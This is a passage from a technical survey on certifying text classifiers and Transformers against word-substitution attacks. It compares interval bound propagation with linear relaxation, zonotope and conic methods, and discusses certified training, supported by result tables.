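| Transformer | IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 82.0 |
| Transformer | forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 82.0 |
| Transformer | forward + backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 82.0 |
| LSTM | IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| LSTM | forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.9 |
| LSTM | forward + backward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.9 |

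The Transformer rows are strong evidence that IBP fails there because its bounds are too loose. All three rows use the same network, sentences and substitution sets. At δ = 1, at least 65.0% of the sentences are robust, but IBP certifies almost none of them. Some of the linear methods' advantage comes from using the budget, which IBP can't do. But even at δ = 6, which lets the attacker replace a large part of many short sentences, the better linear method certifies 38.7%. Adding the backward step certifies 3.6 to 4.5 percentage points more sentences than forward propagation alone.

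The table doesn't include accuracy under attack, so how loose the bounds still are is unknown. At δ = 6, the Transformer's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 38.7% to 82.0%. Huang and colleagues' normally trained word model had a robust accuracy of 69.8% at δ = 3, but against a milder list of synonyms.

Linear bounds do best at δ = 1, where they are least needed because running the classifier on every version of a sentence quickly gives the exact answer. With at most 32 words and eight alternatives for each, a sentence has no more than 256 versions with exactly one change. At δ = 2 there are at most about 32,000 versions, which is still manageable for a model this small. Checking every version becomes hard only at the larger budgets, where the linear bounds certify about 40% of the sentences.

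On the LSTM, the linear bounds certify none of SST's 1,821 test sentences, while IBP certifies 0.6%, or about 11. IBP must be tighter than both linear methods on those sentences. Linear relaxation therefore doesn't always fix loose interval bounds, even on a single-layer model.

A likely reason is that even a one-layer LSTM is a long chain of operations. At each word, it multiplies gates by memory and applies several curved activation functions. auto_LiRPA must relax each step, and the resulting errors carry over to the next word. In the one-layer Transformer, each word reaches the output through the same few operations, regardless of sentence length.

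Training may also explain part of the contrast. The LSTM trains for five times as many epochs as the Transformer, and its learning rate in the certified runs is ten times as high (10⁻³ against 10⁻⁴). If the ordinary runs use similar rates, the LSTM's weights may have grown larger, which would widen its bounds. Training both models for the same number of epochs could separate this effect from that of the architecture.

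The table also lacks a row for IBP+Backward, the hybrid that Xu and colleagues use on the certified models. auto_LiRPA's instructions also include it for ordinary models. The large gain on the Transformer was therefore obtained with methods that compute the hidden intervals by forward propagation, and we can't tell how much of it would remain with the hybrid, which needs less computation.

### Results after certified training

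For certified training, Xu and colleagues compare pure IBP with two ways of using IBP+Backward. In the standard one, the training bound is a weighted average,

β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound),

which is sound because both parts are. The weight β falls from 1 to 0 during the ten epochs in which the substitutes move to their full distance. The last 15 epochs use IBP alone. In the alternative version, β stays at 1, so linear bounds remain in use to the end.

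The next table shows all the results as percentages. "Linear, then IBP" is the standard version and "linear throughout" is the alternative. Xu and colleagues use IBP to test the models trained with pure IBP, and IBP+Backward to test the others. For a training budget of 6, they train each model with five random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. The other rows give no standard deviation.

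| Model and training budget | Training | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 | δ = 6 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 | IBP | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Transformer, 1 | linear throughout | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| Transformer, 1 | linear, then IBP | 77.3 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Transformer, 6 | IBP | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 76.6 ± 0.30 | 78.4 ± 0.34 |
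| Transformer, 6 | linear, then IBP | 77.4 ± 0.21 | 77.4 ± 0.19 | 77.4 ± 0.19 | 77.4 ± 0.20 | 77.4 ± 0.20 | 77.4 ± 0.19 | 78.5 ± 0.08 |
| LSTM, 1 | IBP | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| LSTM, 1 | linear throughout | 77.3 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 81.7 |
| LSTM, 1 | linear, then IBP | 79.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 81.3 |
| LSTM, 6 | IBP | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 76.2 ± 1.67 | 79.8 ± 1.09 |
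| LSTM, 6 | linear, then IBP | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 76.6 ± 1.42 | 79.4 ± 1.47 |

Changing the training matters far more here than changing the bounds. At δ = 6, the best linear method certifies 38.7% on the ordinarily trained Transformer, while plain IBP certifies about 77% after IBP training, which lowers clean accuracy by three to four points. For the LSTM, certified training is the only approach in the experiment that works, and it lowers clean accuracy by three to six points.

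After IBP training, tighter bounds can raise certified accuracy only slightly, because it can't exceed clean accuracy and the two are already close. The gap is 1.8 points for the Transformers and 3.1 to 3.6 points for the LSTMs. Even an exact verifier could raise certified accuracy by no more than that on the same networks.

### Do linear bounds outperform IBP?

Xu and colleagues conclude that models trained with IBP+Backward outperform those trained with pure IBP. The standard version of IBP+Backward has a higher average than pure IBP in all four comparisons at δ = 1, by 0.4 or 0.8 points, but only one of these gaps is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

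That gap is for the Transformer with a training budget of 6, where the averages are 77.4% and 76.6%. With five runs each and such small spreads, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only about 15 test sentences. For the LSTM with the same budget, the difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.0, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better.

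The rows for a training budget of 1 don't report the spread between runs, but the IBP rows suggest how large it is. IBP doesn't use the budget, so training with a budget of 1 or 6 should be the same procedure. But the LSTM's certified accuracy is 78.2% in one row and averages 76.2% in the other. This two-point difference, presumably due to the random seed, is larger than any gap between pure IBP and the standard version.

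IBP's 76.9% for the Transformer holds for any number of substitutions, while the linear method's 77.1% at δ = 6 holds for up to six. This difference slightly favours the linear method, though it may hardly matter on sentences this short.

A more serious problem is that each gap is between two separately trained networks that were also tested with different methods. The 0.8 points could come from a better network, tighter bounds at test time, or both. Testing one trained network with both methods would settle this, but the published table has no such result.

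The training schedule makes it even harder to attribute the gain to linear bounds. They have full weight only at the very start, when the substitutes coincide with the original word and there is nothing to bound. Their weight falls to half midway through the growth phase and to zero by the time the substitutes reach their true positions. Xu and colleagues note that they therefore end up training without any limit on the number of substitutions, whatever the nominal budget. If linear bounds help here, it is by guiding the early phase towards a network on which IBP then works well.

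The alternative version, which keeps the linear bounds to the end, gives worse results. Its certified accuracy falls from 77.0% at δ = 1 to 73.9% at δ = 6 on the Transformer, and from 77.3% to 72.0% on the LSTM. Most of this decline comes from training these models against only one substitution, while the others were trained against up to six, so it is not evidence against linear bounds. The fair comparison is at δ = 1, the budget these models were trained for. At that budget, the alternative's certified accuracy is 0.1 points higher than pure IBP's on the Transformer and 0.9 points lower on the LSTM, and it is lower than the standard version's on both. The alternative has the highest clean accuracy among the models with a training budget of 1, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues did not report the alternative for a training budget of 6, which would have shown how well it performs when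 the attacker may change more words.

A tighter bound is therefore not necessarily a better training objective. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes the same pattern in the wider literature, where training on interval bounds has given the best empirical results even though they are the least accurate.

### Short sentences and a single layer

The experiment allows at most 32 tokens and six substitutions, far fewer than in Jia and colleagues' task on full-length reviews. The ordinary Transformer's certified accuracy falls by only half a percentage point between δ = 5 and δ = 6, but this may be because many sentences have few influential words left to replace. A long review could have dozens of such words, and the effects of replacing them would add up.

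The method that did best also needs more computation for longer texts, because forward propagation needs a coefficient for every input number that may change. If each embedding has 64 numbers, like the hidden layer, a 32-token sentence has at most 2,048 such numbers, while a long review can have tens of thousands.

A one-layer experiment doesn't test the effect of depth. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* measured how far a word's vector can move in any direction before the certificate fails. On a one-layer model, IBP certified an average distance of 0.00031 and linear bounds certified 0.483. On a two-layer SST model, the distances were 0.00000038 and 0.315. The advantage of linear bounds on ordinarily trained Transformers therefore seems to grow with depth, though the two models also differ in accuracy (91.5% and 83.5%), so depth may not be the only cause. A one-layer experiment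 also can't show whether certified training would still close the gap on deeper text models.

### Replications and newer results

No independent replication of the two tables seems to have been published, although one would need little equipment. According to auto_LiRPA's instructions, all the Transformer and LSTM experiments can run on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. auto_LiRPA also includes a certified Transformer and a certified LSTM for download, with a command that tests them using IBP+Backward. Running the same command with IBP instead should give the missing comparison of both methods on one network.

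Later work has mostly changed the task or the method, so it doesn't directly confirm or overturn these figures. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, presents a way to certify and train models against combinations of edits such as synonym substitution and word duplication, and reports more robust models than existing techniques produced. For Transformers, the survey part of *NLP Verification* (2024) describes DeepT, a verifier for synonym attacks that can handle much larger networks than the method in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. *S-GBT* (2026) presents a certified defence for Jia and colleagues' version of the task, in which every word may change, so its results would not fit into the columns above.

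Linear bounds for Transformers have become tighter since 2020. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved the relaxation of the products inside attention. They tested it on ten sentiment models, including the small pretrained model TinyBERT, with 140 verification tasks for each, and got more precise bounds than the 2020 method on most tasks. Their attacker moves word vectors within a ball instead of choosing from a list of substitutes, so the certified accuracies of Xu and colleagues' Transformer might improve by more or less than these results suggest.

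It may be possible to tighten the bounds on ordinarily trained models considerably. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. Its relaxation handles the operations within a head jointly, which requires more computation but gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Ataei also proves that an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for a single head and a list of permitted token substitutions. This does not give an exact certificate for a whole classifier, which combines many heads with other layers.

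## Attention models: products, softmax and depth

Linear bounds worked far better than IBP on Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained Transformer, probably because self-attention repeatedly multiplies numbers that depend on the same words.

A self-attention layer applies three affine maps to each word's vector to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one word, the layer takes the dot product of that word's query with every word's key and divides each product by a constant. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the word's output is the weighted average of all the values. Changing one word can therefore change both the scores and the values.

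### Two errors that grow with depth

When a word attends to itself, its query and key come from the same vector. In the simplest case, both equal one number x in [−1, 1], and the score is x·x, which lies in [0, 1]. But the interval rule for products also combines x = −1 in one factor with x = 1 in the other, so it returns [−1, 1].

Softmax causes a different error. Suppose a layer averages two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1] and whose values are both exactly 5. The true output is always 5, because the weights sum to 1. But interval propagation bounds each weight separately, between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731, so each weighted value lies in [1.345, 3.655] and the sum in [2.69, 7.31]. The upper limit uses two weights that add up to 1.46. The error also grows with the size of the values, even when they are equal. If both values were 50, the interval would be ten times as wide.

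If a second layer uses this output as the query, key and value of both words, every true score is 25, but the product rule puts the scores in [7.2, 53.4]. The scores can then differ by 46, which allows any weight from about 10⁻²⁰ to almost 1, so the second layer's output interval runs from about 0 to 2 × 7.31 = 14.6. A third layer doubles the upper limit again, to 29.2, although the true output is still 5. Once the weights' intervals cover nearly all of [0, 1], each layer multiplies the upper limit by the number of words.

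### Planes around a product

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation to self-attention. For a product xy, they needed planes that stay below or above it whenever x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Since x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y.

In the same way, (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives

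xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane has a smaller average distance from xy over the rectangle. The opposite corners give another pair of planes with the same average distance:

xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y and xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y.

Their method always uses the first pair.

The planes help when the factors depend on the same input. For example, let y = 3 − x with x in [1, 2]. The product xy lies in [2, 2.25], but interval arithmetic gives [1, 4]. The lower plane, x + y − 1, equals 2 for every x, so the lower bound is exact. The upper plane, 2x + y − 2, equals x + 1, so the upper bound is 3.

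For x·x on [−1, 1], the result is worse than with intervals. The lower plane is −x − y − 1, which becomes −2x − 1 when y = x and falls to −3 at x = 1. The upper bound is exactly 1. The lower plane touches the product along two edges of the square but lies far below it at the opposite corner, x = y = 1, which is an input that can occur.

### Softmax in steps

Shi and colleagues split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. An exponential is convex, so its chord bounds it from above over the interval and any tangent bounds it from below. They normally take the tangent at the middle of the interval, but move the tangent point left if the line would otherwise reach zero, because the next step divides by the sum of the exponentials. They also bound the reciprocal with a chord and a tangent, and use the planes above to bound its product with the exponential.

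How well this works depends on the width of the score intervals. In the example with two values of 5, scores in [0, 0.1] give output bounds of [4.98, 5.06], while interval propagation gives [4.75, 5.25]. But with scores in [0, 1], the same steps give about [3.2, 13.5], while interval propagation gives [2.69, 7.31]. Each step relaxes the result of the previous one, and with wide intervals the accumulated error outweighs the benefit of tracking the scores.

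### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

Backward propagation takes a lot of computation in a Transformer because each position depends on all the others. With n words and m sub-layers, the number of coefficient matrices is proportional to m²n². Shi and colleagues use forward propagation inside the attention layers and backward propagation for the rest. When the backward calculation reaches an attention layer, it substitutes that layer's stored linear functions of the input and skips the earlier layers. This reduces the number of matrices by a factor of n, provided that few words can change.

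To test the combination, they shrank their models' hidden layers by 75% so that fully backward propagation could run. On a model for SST, the film-review sentences from earlier experiments, forward propagation took 12.6 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.366. Fully backward propagation took 179 seconds and certified 0.439. The combination certified the same 0.439 in 24 seconds.

### Certified radii on Yelp and SST

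These radii measure how far a word's vector can move, not which synonyms can replace the word. The attacker chooses one or two words and can move each vector anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original position. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the method proves that the prediction stays the same. Concretization is easy for a ball because, if distance is Euclidean, a linear function with coefficients c can rise or fall by at most ε times the length of c.

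Shi and colleagues trained models with one to three layers on SST and on Yelp, a set of business reviews. For each model, they took ten correctly classified test sentences and tried every position. The sentences had at most 32 words, or 16 for changes to two words. The table shows average Euclidean radii. The column "nearest harmful word" gives the average distance to the closest vocabulary word that changes the prediction.

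| Dataset, layers | One word, IBP | One word, linear | Nearest harmful word | Two words, IBP | Two words, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.035 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
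| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.083 |

Each additional layer divides IBP's one-word radius by 300 to 1,400, and the linear radius by 1.4 to 3.3. With three layers, the linear radius is at least 100 million times as large as IBP's. Clean accuracy hardly changes with depth within each dataset, so differences in accuracy can't explain why the radii shrink.

Linear bounds still certify much smaller radii in deeper models. On Yelp, the certified radius falls from roughly half the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction to 7% of it, while that distance stays about the same. Some of this gap may not be looseness, because a ball also contains points that match no word, and some of those points may change the prediction.

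Run times also rise with depth. Liu and colleagues later found that the method took 0.06, 0.17, 1.05 and 11.4 seconds per task on SST models with one, two, three and six layers, using two recent graphics processors.

The results depend heavily on leaving the division out of layer normalisation. With the standard version, the one-layer Yelp model had a certified radius of 0.019, about a thousandth of the distance to the nearest harmful word (15.4). Bounding the division tightly requires a good lower bound on the variance, which is a sum of squares. But when the number being squared may be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is 0.

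### What a ball implies for word substitution

A certified ball covers a synonym list only if it contains every synonym. Liu and colleagues, who use the same kind of ball, acknowledge that it may contain few meaningful words. The ball also extends in every direction, while the synonyms occupy only a few points, so a model can be robust to all the synonyms and still have a small certified radius. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) adds that such balls represent only substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps.

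When only one word can change, trying every substitute is a simpler way to get an exact answer. Shi and colleagues ran the classifier with every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changes the prediction, and so whether any single substitution can change it. They couldn't do this for two arbitrary words, but it is still feasible for two words with short synonym lists. Certificates for substitutions become useful when many words may change, which these experiments don't test.

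The radii are more useful as a measure of tightness, and they also show which words a prediction depends on. In each of 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest certified radius relative to the length of its vector. These words had an average sentiment strength of 0.57, on a scale from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or negative, compared with 0.47 for the words picked by gradient size. The words with the largest relative radius averaged 0.01.

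The planes also work for synonym lists, since only concretization has to change, and Xu and colleagues applied linear bounds to such lists. But a synonym's distance from the original word may be much larger than the radii in the table, which makes the score intervals wider. The softmax example shows that relaxing softmax in steps can then lose its advantage over intervals.

### Zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that represents dependence differently, using zonotopes. DeepT writes each number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each varying between −1 and 1. Numbers with the same noise term move together, so x − x is exactly 0. If x ranges over [−1, 1], it is a single noise term, and a product rule that uses the fact that squares are never negative can give the exact range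 [0, 1] for x·x.

The noise terms of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so they can't describe a Euclidean ball exactly. DeepT adds a group of terms whose joint size is limited. Nonlinear operations introduce new noise terms, and DeepT reduces their number as it goes to keep the calculation manageable. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times those of the best earlier method.

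They also tested synonym substitution on long sequences in which every word may change to any of its synonyms. DeepT certified a high share of these sequences, and checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. They describe this as the first such result for Transformers. Xu and colleagues' IBP certificates had already covered any number of substitutions, but only for a one-layer Transformer that read at most 32 tokens.

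### Softmax in one step

Relaxing softmax one operation at a time treats its numerator and denominator as independent, though both contain the same exponential. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the linear bounds on each softmax weight with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. They derived one version from exponentials and reciprocals, and another from the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. Both are tighter than the earlier linear bounds, as shown by proof or numerical tests. Convex optimisation can handle these curved bounds, but ordinary linear propagation can't substitute them layer by layer.

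*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) still uses planes but fits them to the whole softmax at once. As in the interval rule for softmax, each weight reaches its maximum at a known corner of the score intervals. The upper plane passes through the softmax at that corner. Its slope in each score is the flatter of the softmax's slope at the corner and the slope of the straight line along that edge of the box. The lower plane is built the same way at the corner where the weight reaches its minimum. The method calculates each score's slope separately, so the number of cases does not grow exponentially with sentence length.

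In the example with two values of 5 and scores in [0, 1], these planes give [4.66, 5.34]. If one score rises, the bound on one weight rises as much as the bound on the other falls, so the scores cancel in the sum.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 12 layers and vectors of up to 512 numbers. Their method improved on Shi and colleagues' by at most 9% on three-layer SST models and by 16% to 31% on 12-layer ones, and took about the same time. The abstract gives a largest gain of 3.24 times, but the largest ratio in the published comparison is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model.

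They also combined their softmax relaxation with zonotopes and compared it with DeepT. The next table gives average Euclidean radii on Yelp for vectors of 128 numbers, with seconds per word in brackets.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 (5.6) | 0.181 (5.5) | 0.194 (24.1) | 0.216 (12.0) |
| 6 | 0.0056 (26.8) | 0.0081 (22.2) | 0.088 (48.4) | 0.078 (26.7) |
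| 12 | not given | not given | 0.025 (112.4) | 0.068 (50.9) |

At six layers, DeepT's radius is about 16 times that of Shi and colleagues' method and 11 times that of GaLileo with ordinary planes. These figures come from separate experiments on a few random sentences each, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. For deeper models, using zonotopes therefore seems to matter more than using better softmax planes. Combining the two doesn't always give better results, partly because a zonotope needs parallel upper and lower planes, which rules out some of the slopes GaLileo would otherwise use.

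Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is faster than Shi and colleagues' backward approach but doesn't give better verification results. This contradicts the table, unless they mean fully backward propagation. That method is slower than the combination but might give tighter bounds in deep models, where the combination passes through many attention layers in the looser forward direction.

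### Mixing the planes around a product

In 2026, two groups found the same way to tighten the bounds on products, which is to average the planes. Each product has two equally good lower planes and two equally good upper planes, and any weighted average of two sound planes is also sound. For x·x on [−1, 1], averaging the two lower planes raises the lower bound from −3 to −1. For x(3 − x) on [1, 2], averaging the two upper planes reduces the upper bound from 3 to 2.5, while the true maximum is 2.25.

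Huang and colleagues prove that every such mixture has the same average distance from the product, so this average can't determine which one to use. A certificate depends on the distance at the input where the model comes closest to an error. Nobody knows that input in advance, so Huang and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the mixture to improve the final bound. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound. The curved bound is a third closer to the product on average than any plane. Their methods verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not.

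Liu and colleagues get the mixture from a ReLU. The larger of two lower planes L₁ and L₂ is

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁),

and replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(L₂ − L₁) gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. Gradient descent can then adjust the slopes α, as in α-CROWN. On six-layer models, this certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as with Shi and colleagues' planes. The gain on TinyBERT, which has four layers, was up to about 2.7 times. On one-layer models there was little or no gain.

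The optimisation increased the time per task from 11 to 974 seconds for a six-layer SST model and from 4 to 281 seconds for TinyBERT. Liu and colleagues also tried a fast rule that picks one of the two planes according to the range of their difference. It took only 10% to 70% longer than the original method and gave gains of up to 1.8 times. However, the published formula calculates this range from the intervals of the two factors, which always makes it symmetric about zero, so the rule has no basis for choosing a plane. The gains presumably come from tighter ranges calculated in the program.

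### Certifying single heads of GPT-2

Mixing planes can't recover the exact range of x·x, because every plane has to be sound for two independent factors. Ataei's conic method accounts for both factors being the same x. It introduces a variable Y for the square and requires the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, Y) to be positive semidefinite, so Y is at least x². The lower bound on x·x is then 0, the correct value. The same construction covers all products of the input numbers at once, and a separate constraint represents the exponentials in softmax.

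Ataei also identifies a different source of difficulty from the work on softmax. He proves that finding the exact worst case of one attention head is NP-hard when the query can vary and each word's vector lies in a box, even with only two words. If the query is fixed, the worst case can be computed exactly in polynomial time despite the softmax. Linear methods lose precision because they add up the worst error of every operation, even though there may be no single input that causes all of those errors at once.

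His bound also approaches the true worst case faster as the permitted change gets smaller. Halving the radius cuts the gap between them to about a quarter, while the gap for interval bounds only halves. The output's true range also halves, so interval bounds overestimate it by about the same proportion however small the change is.

Ataei tested each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately. The changes apply to each head's normalised input vectors, so the certificates do not cover the layer normalisation before the head or the effect of one block on the next.

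### The distance to deployed language models

Shi and colleagues left out BERT in 2020 because it was too hard to verify tightly. The largest complete model in the later experiments described here is GaLileo's, which has 12 layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 14 million weights outside the word embeddings. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, more than 10,000 times as many.

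The certificates for the larger models are also weak. With 512-dimensional vectors and one changed word, GaLileo's average Euclidean radius on SST fell from 0.233 for three layers to 0.011 for 12. The radius also shrinks as more words change. On a three-layer SST model with 128-dimensional vectors, it was 0.337 for one word, 0.149 for two and 0.047 for five, when Zhang and colleagues chose the most sensitive words in each sentence.

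Most of these models use the simplified layer normalisation. Their task is also simpler than a deployed language model's, because they sort short texts into two classes. A deployed language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a certificate for a whole answer would have to hold at every step.

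## Training with loose and with tight bounds

In Xu and colleagues' text classifiers, certified training removed almost all of the difference between interval and linear bounds, and keeping linear bounds in the loss until the end of training did not clearly help. Nearly all the research on why this happens uses image classifiers, where an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. ε is written as a fraction of the pixel range, which runs from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8.

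### How a network adapts to its intervals

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each vary by ε in either direction. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂. The output equals 2x₁, so it can vary by 2ε in either direction. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and the output a radius of 4ε. The extra 2ε comes from x₂, which reaches the output along two paths that cancel. If the training loss includes the IBP bound, training can tighten that bound by shrinking both weights on x₂ equally, which leaves the output unchanged.

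Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define the tightness of a network as

τ = (width of the true range) / (width of the IBP interval).

In the example τ is 0.5. At τ = 1 the intervals are exact, and at τ = 0.001 they are a thousand times too wide. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues measure τ on a box around an input that is small enough that no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear inside it. On a small digit classifier, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value up to ε = 0.05.

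Networks start out with very loose intervals, which IBP training has to tighten. For two linear layers with random weights and n neurons between them, τ is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500. These factors multiply with depth, so τ is at most about 0.003 for four layers of that width.

Exact intervals require all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign, because any cancellation makes the IBP interval too wide. This is a severe restriction. With two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, there are four paths, and the product of their signs is always positive because each weight appears in two paths. With more hidden neurons, exactness requires every neuron to have the same four path signs, so the signs of three of the input-output effects determine the sign of the fourth. Such a network can't have one output that rises with both inputs and another that rises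 with x₁ and falls with x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free.

The rule requires all the weights involved to be nonzero. It doesn't apply to a network in which each output has its own hidden neuron, but such a network has less capacity because its outputs can't share neurons.

Mao and colleagues compared five kinds of training on the same four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training uses attacks but no bounds. COLT uses bounds other than intervals, IBP-R adds a mild penalty based on interval bounds, and SABR propagates intervals from a smaller box. Accuracies are percentages, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

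| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP training makes the intervals nearly exact, and clean accuracy falls as τ rises. At ε = 2/255, the loss of clean accuracy isn't worthwhile, since IBP also has the lowest certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, IBP and SABR have higher certified accuracy than the methods with looser intervals. So a network can be robust without tight intervals, but certifying it then requires a stronger verifier, and this approach seems to stop working at the larger ε.

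The restriction on the weights may also be why Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN couldn't fit its training reviews. They found that making it deeper or wider didn't help. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers but kept rising with width, with diminishing returns. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2%.

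### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) used five kinds of bound to test whether tighter bounds train better networks, as they should if IBP training loses so much accuracy because its bounds are loose. They measured how tight each kind is on an ordinarily trained classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by adding up the certified share of examples over a range of ε. They then trained networks with each kind of bound and certified them with the same one.

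CROWN and DeepZ are linear methods, and CROWN-IBP is the hybrid that starts from IBP's hidden intervals. hBox tracks affine layers and decided ReLUs exactly, but gives an undecided ReLU the constant bounds 0 and u, as IBP does. The last three columns show certified accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Bounds | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 |
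|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 74.0 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 70.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 64.2 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | 57.3 | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest method and gives the best result in all three columns. Across the six combinations of data and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried, a tighter method beat it only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% against IBP's 40.4% on pictures of clothing.

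hBox is the clearest case, because it is provably tighter than IBP on every network. Take the weights with the highest certified accuracy under IBP. On those same weights, hBox certifies every example that IBP certifies and perhaps more. A perfect training procedure would therefore do at least as well with hBox, yet in the fully connected network it did 17 points worse. The fault must lie in the search for good weights.

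### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which a single neuron is enough to produce. Let

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable weight w.

For w between −1 and 1, the neuron's input interval [w − 1, w + 1] contains 0, and the true minimum of y is 1, which is also IBP's lower bound. CROWN's adaptive rule chooses its lower line by comparing the two ends of this interval. For w ≤ 0 it chooses the flat line, which gives a lower bound of 1. For w just above 0 it chooses the line with slope 1, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, although the network barely changes. Gradient descent can't take this drop into account, because the gradient on either side doesn't reflect it.

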